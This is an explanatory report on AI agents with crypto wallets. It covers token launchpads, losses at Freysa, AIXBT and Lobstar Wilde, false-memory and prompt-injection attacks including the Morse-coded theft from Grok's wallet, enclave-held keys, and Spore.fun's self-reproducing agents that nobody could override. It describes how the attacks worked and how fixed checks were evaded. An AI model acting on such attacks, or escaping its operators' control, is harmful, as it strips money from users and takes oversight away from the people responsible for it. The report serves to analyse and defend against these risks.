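Farcaster bought Clanker on 23 October 2025, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. Farcaster promised to buy the CLANKER token with two thirds of Clanker's fee income and to keep the rest for taxes. CLANKER rose more than 360% in a week to a record of nearly $143, as Omelchenko reported in *CLANKER Jumps 350% After Farcaster Acquires the AI Token Launchpad*.

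Clanker's team also had a vault of tokens from its early versions, which had collected part of their fees in whatever token people were trading. The team destroyed these tokens. Farcaster said that selling them would probably have affected their prices, and that destroying them made more sense for legal and tax reasons.

Neynar, a company that makes software for Farcaster apps, later bought Farcaster and took over Clanker. DefiLlama shows no purchases of CLANKER after April 2026, although fees have continued to come in.

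The operator cannot withdraw the liquidity, but it can change how creators collect their fees. In November 2025, Farcaster introduced a new way to claim fees on older tokens. Creators with an ordinary wallet did not need to do anything, but those who had put a smart contract in charge of their fees might need to update it or lose the money permanently. An agent with such a contract would have needed someone to read the notice and make any necessary update.

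### Tokens from OpenClaw agents

The record month, February 2026, followed a craze for OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. Many people sent their agents to Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post and reply to each other. A new launchpad called Clawnch let these agents create tokens through Clanker's contracts and collect the trading fees. By early February, it had issued more than 8,600 tokens and agents had earned over $1.3 million, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. That averages about $150 a token, though a few popular tokens probably brought in most of it.

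The best-known agent of the craze received its income without creating a token. Austin Griffith, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, had built an agent with a wallet to write blockchain apps. On 26 January somebody else launched a token called CLAWD and directed all the creator fees to the agent. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* credited the token to Griffith and reported a peak market value of $40 million. Griffith later clarified that neither he nor the agent had deployed it. A stranger had also given money to Truth Terminal, though not as a stream of fees.

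Clawnch's index has since grown to about 140,000 tokens, including some from related services, according to Base's *Clawnch Plugin*. It is harder to tell how many of them agents chose to create. Some launches are digitally signed by a registered agent, while others come from anonymous posts. Even a signature does not show that a model had the idea. In the launch procedure Base describes for AI assistants, the user confirms the token's details and approves the transaction.

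There is also good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents were acting independently. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 137,485 posts on the site, found the same token-minting message 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which suggested that a few operators were running many agents to promote tokens. Posts about crypto received an average score of 34.3 from other accounts, compared with 96.3 for other posts. DL News reported that a security firm had found that a single bot created more than 500,000 fake accounts, so the number of registered agents doesn't show how many agents were really on the site.

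The Defiant's *The OpenClaw x Crypto Ecosystem* described the launchpads and agent wallets as mostly "very early experiments" and found relatively little serious financial activity by agents. Clanker's fees fell by more than 90% between February and March, which supports this assessment.

### Tokens are cheap and buyers are scarce

Base's instructions for launching a token through Clawnch don't require registration, a password or a test to prove that the user is human. The agent only has to pay for gas. Any agent that can send one transaction can create a token, and it can create another if nobody buys the first.

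The code gives a new token no advantage because everyone uses the same code. *Names without information* (2026) studied 458,174 tokens from four.meme, a launchpad similar to pump.fun, and found identical code in all 2,000 it sampled. Almost 10% of the tokens never traded, and 99.61% failed to raise enough money within 30 days to move to a public exchange. Clanker's tokens skip this hurdle because they start on a public exchange, but having a trading pool doesn't create demand for them.

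Names are just as easy to copy. PARADOX had five duplicates within a week of the bots' argument. Base warns that many tokens share a ticker and that buyers need to check the contract address.

Of the first 3,500 Clanker tokens, Haig found only three that had reached a market value of $10 million or more. They were CLANKER, the bot's first token; LUM, which came with a story about two AIs working together; and ANON, which belonged to an app for anonymous posting and attracted attention after Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin bought some. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025), a study of Farcaster, associates both Clanker's launch and Buterin's purchase with jumps in the number of users linking a wallet to their account.

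An agent can attract attention too, as Truth Terminal did, but its tokens don't automatically benefit. Aether's name was attached to both LUM and the tokens from the argument. In March 2025, LUM was one of only eleven actively traded Clanker tokens worth more than $1 million. None of the thirteen tokens that the bots had created unprompted was among them.

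## Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde: how agents lost money

In November 2024 Freysa, an agent in a public game, paid out about $47,000 after a player deceived the model. In March 2025 AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about $100,000 to someone who had gained access to its operator's control panel. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde tried to tip a stranger about $300 but sent its entire holding of its own memecoin, because a crash had wiped out its record of what it owned.

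### Freysa's prize pool

Freysa went live on 22 November 2024 with one instruction, never to transfer money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to release its prize pool would win it all. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's code page, gives a starting pool of $3,000 and a fee of $10 for the first message. Each message raised the fee by 0.78%, up to a maximum of $4,500. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of each fee went into the pool and the developers took 30%.

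The game could also end without a winner. After 1,500 failed attempts, a timer would start, and each new message would reset it. ForkLog reports that if the timer ran out, the last player to send a message would get 10% of the pool and all participants would share the rest.

The developers had published the game's code and the model's instructions, so players could see that the model had one function for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. Some players posed as security auditors and others tried gaslighting, according to Alea Research. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd, from a player called p0pular.eth, won 13.19 ether. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* reports a prize of $47,316.05, 195 players and a final message fee of $449.22. A player paying that fee could expect to profit on average if the message had a better than 1 in 105 chance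 of working.

Nearly all of the prize came from fees paid by players who lost. If the pool grew only through its 70% share of fees, players had paid about $63,000 in total, and the developers kept about $19,000 of it. Both figures are approximate because the price of ether changed.

In the winning message, p0pular.eth imitated an administrator's session and told the model to leave out security warnings, as The Decoder explains. p0pular.eth also falsely claimed that the approval function was for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model's standing instruction prohibited only outgoing payments, so it called the approval function, and the code sent the pool to p0pular.eth. ForkLog repeats the false definition of the function as fact.

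A few lines of ordinary code could have blocked every outgoing payment from Freysa's wallet, but the game depended on leaving that decision to the model. The model rejected 481 of 482 attempts, which would be a good record if each failure cost little, but the one failure emptied the wallet.

### The intruder in AIXBT's control panel

AIXBT, a bot that posts market commentary on X and has a token on Virtuals, lost 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives two explanations. Its summary attributes the loss to "malicious prompting", which sounds like what happened to Freysa. Its headline and its account of the operator's statement instead describe a hacker with unauthorised access to the dashboard the team used to control the bot.

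The operator's account of a break-in is more convincing. The team responded by pausing the dashboard and moving to new keys, which makes sense after a break-in but would not stop strangers from talking the model into paying them. The two explanations may describe the same event, since an intruder in the dashboard could type an order to the model just as the operator would. The operator had a motive to defend the model, because the value of AIXBT's token depended on the model's reputation, but admitting to a break-in also made the team look bad. The Block did not rule out a scam.

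The AIXBT loss is therefore poor evidence that models are gullible. A model is supposed to follow orders from its operator's panel, so a more suspicious one would probably have lost the money too. Stronger security on the panel might have prevented the loss, as might requiring payments to have a second approval that couldn't be given from the panel. The team could replace the keys, which also suggests that people, rather than the bot, had custody of the funds.

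### Lobstar Wilde's tip

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL and told it to become a millionaire and make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash believed developers should shape an agent's personality and desires rather than tell it what not to do.

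Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and sent the agent 5% of the supply. Trading fees from the coin also went to its wallet. The agent began tipping people who asked for help on X, often adding an insult.

Two days after Pash's announcement, an X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send him that amount in LOBSTAR, roughly $300 to $320, but sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens. It posted, "I just tried to send a beggar four dollars," which also misstated the amount it had meant to send.

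SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. The agent put them at a quarter of a million dollars in a post quoted by ForkLog. The price was changing quickly, which may explain the difference. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, or 9% of the higher valuation. Under the constant-product formula, a sale that brings in 9% of the tokens' value before the sale involves about ten times as many tokens as the pool held beforehand. The agent could hardly have got much more by selling as quickly, so $40,000 is a better estimate of its loss than $441,000.

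According to SolanaFloor's summary of Pash's technical account, the error began when the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded a character limit. The software normally saved a condensed version of the conversation to disk, but the crash prevented this. When Pash started a new session, the agent still had its long-term notes and the files describing its identity, but it had lost the conversation showing that it owned 52 million LOBSTAR and where they had come from.

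The agent then resumed buying a few tokens at a time and giving them away. After one purchase, it checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as newly bought. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the mistake.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a different explanation in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt more than 90 reported agent incidents as simulations and ran current models through them. In their simulation of this incident, the hazard was a token amount in the wrong unit. GPT-5.6-luna, a current model, made the mistake in none of 60 runs, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and weaker model, did make it. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make this mistake. But Pash blames lost memory, which the simulation did not test, so a current model might still have sent the tokens.

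The publicity was worth more than the tip. Within a day LOBSTAR had a market capitalisation of about $13 million, and by the end of the weekend the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. Some traders wondered whether the transfer had been a stunt. Pash's detailed and rather embarrassing explanation counts against this, though nobody outside the project appears to have checked it.

### False memories

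Lobstar Wilde lost a memory by accident, but attackers can also plant false memories in an agent. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, tested this on agents built with ElizaOS, the framework behind ai16z.

The researchers first gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and a wallet. Someone replied to one of its posts with a simple request for 0.001 ether, and the agent paid, on a test network and then with real money on Ethereum. The researchers stopped this attack with a basic defence: they marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

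That defence failed once the attacker could influence the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users, across all platforms, in one database and added parts of this history to later prompts. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing a harmless question and an invented record of earlier exchanges. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When another user, who had never seen that message, later asked the agent on X to transfer some ether, the model treated the invented record as part of its own history and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address.

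To measure the problem, the researchers built a simulated test with 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading, staking and voting, and 564 attacks on them. They compared false memories with ordinary prompt injection. They also tried three sets of instructions: a default set, one with security warnings, and one requiring the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. Combining the results for all the tasks gives these success rates for two of the four models:

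| Instructions | GPT-4o, prompt injection | GPT-4o, false memory | Claude Sonnet 3.7, prompt injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7, false memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 74% | 95% | 2% | 75% |
| Security warnings | 29% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| User confirmation | 5% | 48% | 1% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was good at ignoring commands in outside text, but false memories still worked on it in three quarters of attacks under the default instructions. The test placed those memories directly in the prompt, so it didn't measure how often an attacker would succeed in planting them.

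Telling the model to ask for confirmation made both kinds of attack succeed less often, but it also interfered with ordinary tasks. With no attacker present, GPT-4o completed 25 of the 135 tasks under those instructions, compared with 122 under the default ones. Almost half of the false memories still worked, because the wallet software did not enforce the instruction to ask for confirmation, and some of the planted records included a false approval from the user.

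Extra training helped much more. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 5,200 examples, some containing false memories. The success rate of 121 attacks on simple, one-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model remained as useful as before. However, the researchers did not test the trained model on the longer tasks, and attackers who knew about the training could have designed new attacks.

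### Prompt injection after 2025

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to steal tokens from a wallet belonging to Grok, the AI on X. Grok had the wallet through Bankrbot, an agent that creates tokens and makes transfers in response to posts. The attacker first sent the wallet a membership NFT that unlocked wider transfer powers, according to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and publicly posted the result as a plain-text instruction to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

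Grok only translated a message. The more serious fault was in Bankrbot, which treated Grok's post as proof that the wallet's owner wanted to pay. A stranger could also widen the wallet's powers by sending it a gift, which made this worse because the owner did not have to agree to anything.

Wang and colleagues also recreated this theft in a simulation. None of their five current models repeated it in the main tests, though Llama-3.1-8B did. Across all their simulations involving untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions, while the other four models did so in 7% to 28% of theirs. All five caused more harm when the simulation contained some other hazard instead of injected instructions.

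The incidents they collected show the same pattern. Of the 72 that caused harm outside a test, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Most of these agents were writing code or managing files, so the figures are at best a rough guide to agents with wallets. Ten incidents involved payments or trading, including attacks that researchers had only demonstrated. Four of the ten were prompt injections, and in four an agent took a major step without a limit or confirmation.

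*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested wallet agents more directly, but on a very small scale. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model ten tasks, six of which contained hidden malicious instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake liquidity pool. Opus also refused a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a contract, while Haiku reported trying to comply with both before a safety filter blocked it. Both models proposed depositing money in a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that appeared in documentation they had read, but a fixed list of approved addresses stopped the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two other checks that used a language model as a judge let the deposit through. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than in ordinary use.

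An attacker can also influence a purchase without forging a payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Instructions hidden in a product description could change which product the agent ranked first. The resulting mandate had a valid signature for a product the user had not meant to buy.

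### Why nobody could reverse the payments

A blockchain processes mistaken and intended payments in the same way. In the Freysa and Lobstar Wilde cases, the agents' own software signed the transfers, so the signatures were valid. A bank might have held an unusual transfer for review, and a card company can reverse a disputed payment. Neither an agent nor its developer can cancel a transfer once it is recorded on a blockchain.

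The money comes back only if whoever now controls it signs a new transfer. After the Grok theft, people identified and contacted the attacker, who returned 80% of the funds, according to ThreatCluster. Lobstar Wilde's recipient was free to refuse, and once he sold the tokens, he no longer had them to return. Buying the same number back would soon have cost far more than he received, because they were worth almost $550,000 when SolanaFloor published its report.

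### What a limit or a delay would have saved

If each agent's signing software had refused transfers above $500, Lobstar Wilde could still have sent its usual tips but not the 53 million tokens. That limit would have required a reliable price for LOBSTAR, which is hard to get for a new memecoin. A rule against sending more than, say, 1% of any holding at once would have blocked the transfer without needing a price.

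The same limit would have capped p0pular.eth's payout from Freysa at $500, for a message that cost $449.22. The pool would have been safe, but few people would have paid to play, so Freysa is the one case where the developers had a good reason to leave the limit out.

A spending limit of $500 a day would have reduced AIXBT's loss from about $100,000 to $500, provided the team noticed within a day. But the limit would not have helped if the intruder could have raised it from the same dashboard. Developers can prevent this by setting the limit where the dashboard cannot change it, as some wallet kits do.

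Delays, by contrast, help only if somebody is watching. If Lobstar Wilde's software had held large transfers for a day, Pash would have had time to cancel the mistaken one after the agent joked about it. A delay might also have let AIXBT's team stop the theft before the ether left the wallet. In Freysa's case, a reviewer would have seen that accepting a donation did not require paying out the whole pool, but cancelling the payment would have cheated the winner.

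Each safeguard has drawbacks. A trading agent that waits a day may miss the price it wanted, so a delay suits payments to new recipients better than swaps. A list of approved addresses could have stopped the false-memory thefts, unless the attacker could change the list, but *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* warns that such lists are impractical for people who often pay someone new. An approved list would also have prevented Lobstar Wilde from tipping strangers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents caused no harm in 135 sessions in which a simulated user had to confirm their actions, or in 141 in which software tracked where the data in an action came from. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks when it needed confirmation, compared with 18 of 27 with tracking. The researchers did not try to attack the confirmation step, but they did try to get around fixed checks such as spending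 caps and approved lists. Harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with these checks, and in 98 of 352 when the researchers changed the form of the forbidden action so that the check no longer detected it.

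## Agents whose keys no person was meant to hold

Most of the agents described so far had an owner who held the wallet's key or could copy it from a server. On 29 October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops Ethereum software, launched an agent called tee_hee with passwords and a wallet key that none of them had seen. Software had generated these secrets in a secure enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Two months later, Spore.fun put a family of agents in enclaves and made their survival depend on the price of the tokens they issued.

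The builders of tee_hee had Truth Terminal in mind. Ayrey could have written any of its posts himself, and its followers had no way to check. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* argues that a promise not to interfere would not have helped, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

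### How an enclave keeps a key from its operator

A program in an enclave creates its private key there and sends out only the matching address. To make a payment, it signs the transaction inside the enclave and sends out only the signed transaction. Nobody has to see the key, but a dishonest programmer could still write code that printed it. Outsiders therefore need to know exactly which program is running.

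Outsiders can check which code an enclave loaded through remote attestation. The enclave system records a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters one character of the code. The hardware then issues a signed certificate, called a quote, which contains the fingerprint and has a signature that can be traced to the manufacturer's public key. An outsider computes the fingerprint of the published code and compares it with the one in the quote. If they match, and nobody has broken the hardware, the enclave loaded that code.

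tee_hee ran on TDX, Intel's enclave technology, using software called Dstack from Phala, whose network rents out enclave servers. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* shows how one register in the hardware can record several items in order. The register starts at zero, and each item changes it by the rule

new value = H(old value followed by the item's fingerprint),

where H is the hash function SHA-384. Nobody can remove an item or swap two of them without changing the final value. tee_hee's register recorded three: the operating system's files, the file specifying the agent's program, and a security certificate. Anyone with those three fingerprints could recompute the value in the quote.

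A quote also has space for a short message from the program. tee_hee's program put the name of its X account there immediately after changing the account's password. Anyone who read the code could see that it produced this message only after taking over the account, so the quote tied the account to the code.

### tee_hee's seven days

The wallet was easier to set up than the X account, because a program can create a private key without any company's cooperation. A company controls X accounts, so the builders had to supply one, along with an email account and the passwords to both. The program replaced both passwords with new ones generated inside the enclave and closed the other routes by which the builders could have got back in. It then posted every 30 minutes, starting with a post that gave its Ethereum address.

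The builders planned for the program to have sole control of the account for a week. On 5 November, seven days after launch, the program was due to reveal the account's credentials to its administrators, who could take the account back or pass it to another AI. Nous Research published this plan at the start, so it does not show what the administrators eventually did. The plan does not mention releasing the wallet's key.

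For that week, outsiders had better evidence of an agent's independence than Truth Terminal or ai16z had offered. The quote supported the claim that a known program had taken control of a named account and that the people who had supplied the account could no longer post from it.

The evidence was incomplete, though. The builders could not publish the file naming the agent's program because it also contained access keys for outside services. Phala's post links to a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that the file named the published program without revealing the file itself, so its other settings remained hidden. Phala also acknowledged that outsiders could not yet reproduce the operating system exactly from its source code.

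The builders announced the agent at 4:11 pm Pacific time and released all the code at 7:19 pm, according to Phala's timeline. By 4:45 pm, before the code was out, a stranger had created a memecoin called TEE. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the coin's market capitalisation approached $50 million within six hours and later fell to $20 million.

Nous Research said the agent had no connection with any token, and Phala said the attestation made this easy to verify. Attestation could show that the agent's program contained no code for creating the TEE token, but not who had bought it. ChainCatcher cites an X user who found that the first address to send tee_hee money had also bought TEE very early. The payment does not implicate the builders, because tee_hee had published its address and a speculator could have sent the money to make the token look official.

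### What the enclave left in other hands

Allen and colleagues distinguish three things a trusted computer can offer: integrity (nobody has tampered with the program), confidentiality (nobody can read its secrets) and availability (it keeps running). Enclaves are designed to provide the first two. tee_hee ran on a single machine, and its builders wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug".

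The language model was not in the enclave either. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes them on to AI models, and Nous Research said it was trusting OpenRouter to return the model's real answers. The attestation covered the program that requested each post, but not the computer that generated it. OpenRouter could have altered the answers or stopped serving the account.

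Grigor and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which a notarised record of the encrypted connection proves that an answer came from a particular company's server. They built a trading agent that attached these proofs to its decisions, and in their tests the overhead was typically less than three times that of an ordinary request. Users must still trust that the company runs the model it advertises. The agent's operator could also withhold an embarrassing answer, or delay it until it no longer mattered, and the published answers would still pass the check.

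An enclave also doesn't improve the model's decisions. Alqithami warns that an agent can take "technically valid but financially harmful" actions even without an attacker. If Lobstar Wilde's key had been in an enclave, the software would still have signed away 53 million tokens, and attestation would only have confirmed that the right program signed the transfer.

### Breaking the enclave

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware itself. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker puts a device between a computer's processor and its memory and records the traffic between them. The researchers used these recordings to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations.

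Someone who steals an agent's private key can take its money. A stolen attestation key may be worse, because its holder can issue a valid quote for a program that is not running in an enclave, and outsiders who check the quote would find nothing wrong. The researchers showed that this defeated the guarantees for applications that relied on Dstack, the software tee_hee had used.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, puts the cost at $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes. The post contrasts this with Google's data centres, where armed guards and biometric locks would keep a stranger away from the hardware. Those defences are less reassuring against the machine's owner, whom the enclave has to keep out. On a network where anyone can rent out a computer, every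 host has the physical access the attack needs.

There is no sign that anyone used such an attack on tee_hee, which launched a year before the disclosure. But the claim that no person could get an agent's key now depends on both the chip's design and who has physical access to the server.

### Spore.fun's rules for survival

Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents" in which only AI could create AI. For their study of it, *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 of the first agent's posts, traced transactions on Solana and interviewed core developers twice.

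Each agent ran on ElizaOS, the framework behind ai16z, inside Phala's enclaves. It launched a token on pump.fun, then opened an X account and promoted itself. Proceeds from the token were supposed to pay its server rent. If the token's paper value reached $500,000, the program created a child with its own wallet and token and a copy of the parent's settings. The design called for random changes to those settings, such as how often the child posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, for example 14 days, had to shut itself down, and any money left went to a common treasury.

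*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes slightly different rules, in which holders of the parent's token voted on the child's characteristics and purpose, and a dead agent's remaining assets went back to its parent.

The $500,000 target was a paper value, and under pump.fun's pricing formula, buyers can push a new token that high by putting in roughly $40,000 between them. One rich enthusiast could therefore have decided that an agent would reproduce. The experiment selected agents whose tokens attracted buyers, and it had no direct way to reward useful work.

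The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six more agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead. The original was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million on paper and a wallet balance of $114,072.

That balance is the best available figure for what a Spore.fun agent accumulated, but it isn't a profit. Hu and Rong do not break down the agent's income or say what it spent on servers, and some of the balance may have been in tokens that were hard to sell. If the wallet's holdings could have been sold for $114,072, they would have paid for about 13 years of computing at $24 a day, the rate implied by Decentralised.co's estimate for a coding agent.

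One developer interviewed for a companion study said the team had also added a kill switch that made the server stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. An agent with years of rent in its wallet could therefore be shut down because traders had lost interest. The rent went to Phala's network, so the team that designed the agents had also given its own network paying customers.

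### Snipers and patches

The main threat to the agents came from snipers. These are traders and bots that buy a new token in its first moments to sell it to later buyers at a higher price. Blockchains made this easy because anyone could watch the wallet that would pay for a child's launch. When the parent created the token, snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block, before ordinary buyers could.

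Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. Since the original agent survived, they probably mean the first attempts to launch children. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money across seven possible tokens and kept the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers then complained, because some had bought tokens that the project abandoned. In a later version, the agent launched candidate tokens, dropped any with suspicious early trading and only then announced the chosen token's address.

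Hu and Rong compare this contest to predators and prey evolving in response to each other. But the defences came from human programmers rather than inherited changes. Without the programmers' patches, the family might have ended almost immediately, and Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need such help are really evolving in the wild.

People also attacked the agents through their memories, as in the experiments with false memories on ElizaOS. An agent stored every reply and mention it received, and trolls repeated an insult until the agent used it too. According to a developer, others posted about "Betty's token" so often that the agent treated the token as its own. The enclave protected the stored text from the server's administrator, but strangers on X had written much of that text.

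### Adam and Eve

Adam and Eve started with identical code. After about two weeks, a developer proposed giving their children "community DNA", meaning features suggested by people. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote different rules for each line based on their responses. Adam's line would launch tokens without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and set money aside for running costs.

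Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different experiences on X, and they caution that the posts do not show conscious intent. The evidence does not establish that experience caused the split, because language models choose their words partly at random, and one model can give opposite answers to the same question without any difference in experience. Asking each agent many times and comparing its answers with those of fresh copies would have helped to distinguish the effect of experience from chance. A developer asked the question, and another person wrote the resulting policy.

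The agents also needed X to keep their accounts open. Suspension was a bigger risk than X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, since the first agent averaged only about 140. Accounts that use X's developer tools must have a verified phone number, and in April 2025 the company introduced a policy against "inauthentic" accounts that gave it broad grounds to remove bots. An agent whose income depends on publicity would struggle to keep operating after losing its account, even if its key and money were untouched.

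### What the builders wanted

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The researchers found participants through developers they already knew of and those developers' contacts, so the study indicates what enthusiasts and insiders thought, but not how common their views were.

The main motive was distrust of people. One participant said buyers felt safer when agents held the keys because the tokens "won't be dumped". Another said AIs would not trick people the way humans do. A third liked that an agent could carry out a group's policy without someone having to "wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction".

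Keeping an agent's keys from people does not by itself protect buyers from dumping, because a program can sell tokens as fast as a person can. Buyers are protected only if the code forbids the sale and nobody can change the code, and even then, insiders may hold tokens in other wallets. One developer explained that updates to their system could be controlled by a single key, several key holders or a vote. If one person can approve an update, that person may be able to replace the program that decides when to sign, without seeing the agent's private key.

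Some of the same people were worried about what they were building. One compared a fully independent agent to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another pointed out that it is very hard to prove an agent is permanently shut down, since another copy could start elsewhere. Several participants disagreed about how serious this was in practice, because most existing agents stop working when companies cut off their data or model access.

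Developers also worried about legal responsibility. One, whose team kept an agent running but had not launched the coin associated with it, concluded that "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". Hu and colleagues think responsibility becomes much less clear once nobody can intervene, and there is clearly no simple answer in existing law for an agent's descendants. Responsibility was easier to assign for Spore.fun, because its developers were known, wrote the patches and had a kill switch.

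The study also overstates how independent the early agents were. It says that Truth Terminal managed its own wallet and that an agent fully managed ai16z, but people controlled the money in both cases. The interviews are more useful than these background passages because they record what developers said about systems they had built.

### How common enclave agents became

*Spore in the Wild* presents ElizaOS as a framework whose agents keep their private keys in enclaves, but this is optional. ElizaOS's *tee integration* documentation says that an enclave is useful for developers who must prove their trustworthiness to users, but "Most agents don't need it." *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* mentions a partnership that lets developers run ElizaOS agents on Oasis, another enclave network, and at least one company using Oasis to develop financial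 agents.

In late 2025, Grigor and colleagues examined seven platforms for "autonomous" agents. The operator controlled the agent's execution on four of them, including Virtuals' GAME framework. The other three, including ElizaOS, offered partial protection. The researchers described ElizaOS's use of enclaves as experimental and considered tee_hee limited in scope.

Researchers have since become more interested in agents that no one can override. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) calls an agent's ability to persist and control resources in this way "agentic sovereignty", and traces it to the infrastructure the agent runs on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and calls such agents a "near-term possibility". Of the cases here, Spore.fun came closest to that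 definition. Its agents issued tokens and created successors, but they relied on speculators for money and on developers to keep successive generations running.

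## Coinbase's wallet kits for agents

Between late 2024 and November 2026, Coinbase released a series of products that let developers, and later ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude, give a program the ability to move money. Coinbase uses enclaves to spare developers the work of looking after keys, whereas the builders of tee_hee put a key in an enclave to show that they could not use it themselves.

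### From a template to a default

On 26 October 2024, the day of Luna's first tips, Base developer Lincoln Murr released Based Agent, a template for agents that could make transactions on Base. Haig reports in *Coinbase Unveils Platform For Deploying AI Agents As Boom Continues* that setting up an agent took five steps, including getting access keys from Coinbase and OpenAI and copying the template. Murr said this took less than three minutes.

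AgentKit followed on 8 November. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) carried the slogan "Every AI Agent Deserves a Wallet" and promised a running agent in less than five minutes. Once a developer has installed the software and entered the access keys, one line of Python, `agent_kit = AgentKit()`, sets it up. If the developer doesn't name a wallet, the kit uses one from Coinbase. According to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, the agent can by default look up its wallet's details, check a balance and transfer assets. Developers can add other tools, such as token swaps.

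Agentic Wallets, which Coinbase launched on 11 February 2026, removed most of the programming. The user types a command, gives an email address and enters a six-digit code. An existing agent can then send, trade and pay by following ready-made instructions called skills. Coinbase says setup takes under two minutes.

Other products connect an assistant to a wallet or account that a person already has. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for linking AI models to outside tools. *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (Roberts, 2026) reported the May launch of Base MCP, which linked wallets on Base to assistants such as Claude. In June, Coinbase for Agents did the same for accounts on the exchange. Base MCP has since been renamed Wallet MCP, and *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (Basis Desk,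 2026) dates its documentation to 9 November.

### What happens when an agent sends money

Suppose an agent built with AgentKit and Coinbase's current wallets decides to pay a designer 20 USDC. The developer's code has already created the agent's wallet with one request to Coinbase. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes most of the steps that follow.

1. The model names the transfer tool and fills in the amount and the designer's address.
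2. The developer's software turns this into a request and signs it with the Wallet Secret, a key that authorises requests to Coinbase. The Wallet Secret is not the wallet's private key and cannot sign a blockchain transaction.
3. Coinbase's servers check the request and pass it to the Secure Signer, a program running in an enclave on Amazon's computers.
4. The Secure Signer confirms that the request came from the developer and that the developer's spending rules allow the payment.
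5. It decrypts the wallet's private key inside the enclave, signs the transaction and returns it, typically in under 200 milliseconds.
6. The transaction goes to the blockchain, unless the recipient's address is on the US sanctions list.

The model acts only in the first step. As in ElizaOS, it never receives the keys, but an attacker can still get it to request a bad payment that the rules allow.

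### Split keys and enclaves

Coinbase has split agents' keys at some times and kept them in an enclave at others. Reports differ on which method it uses.

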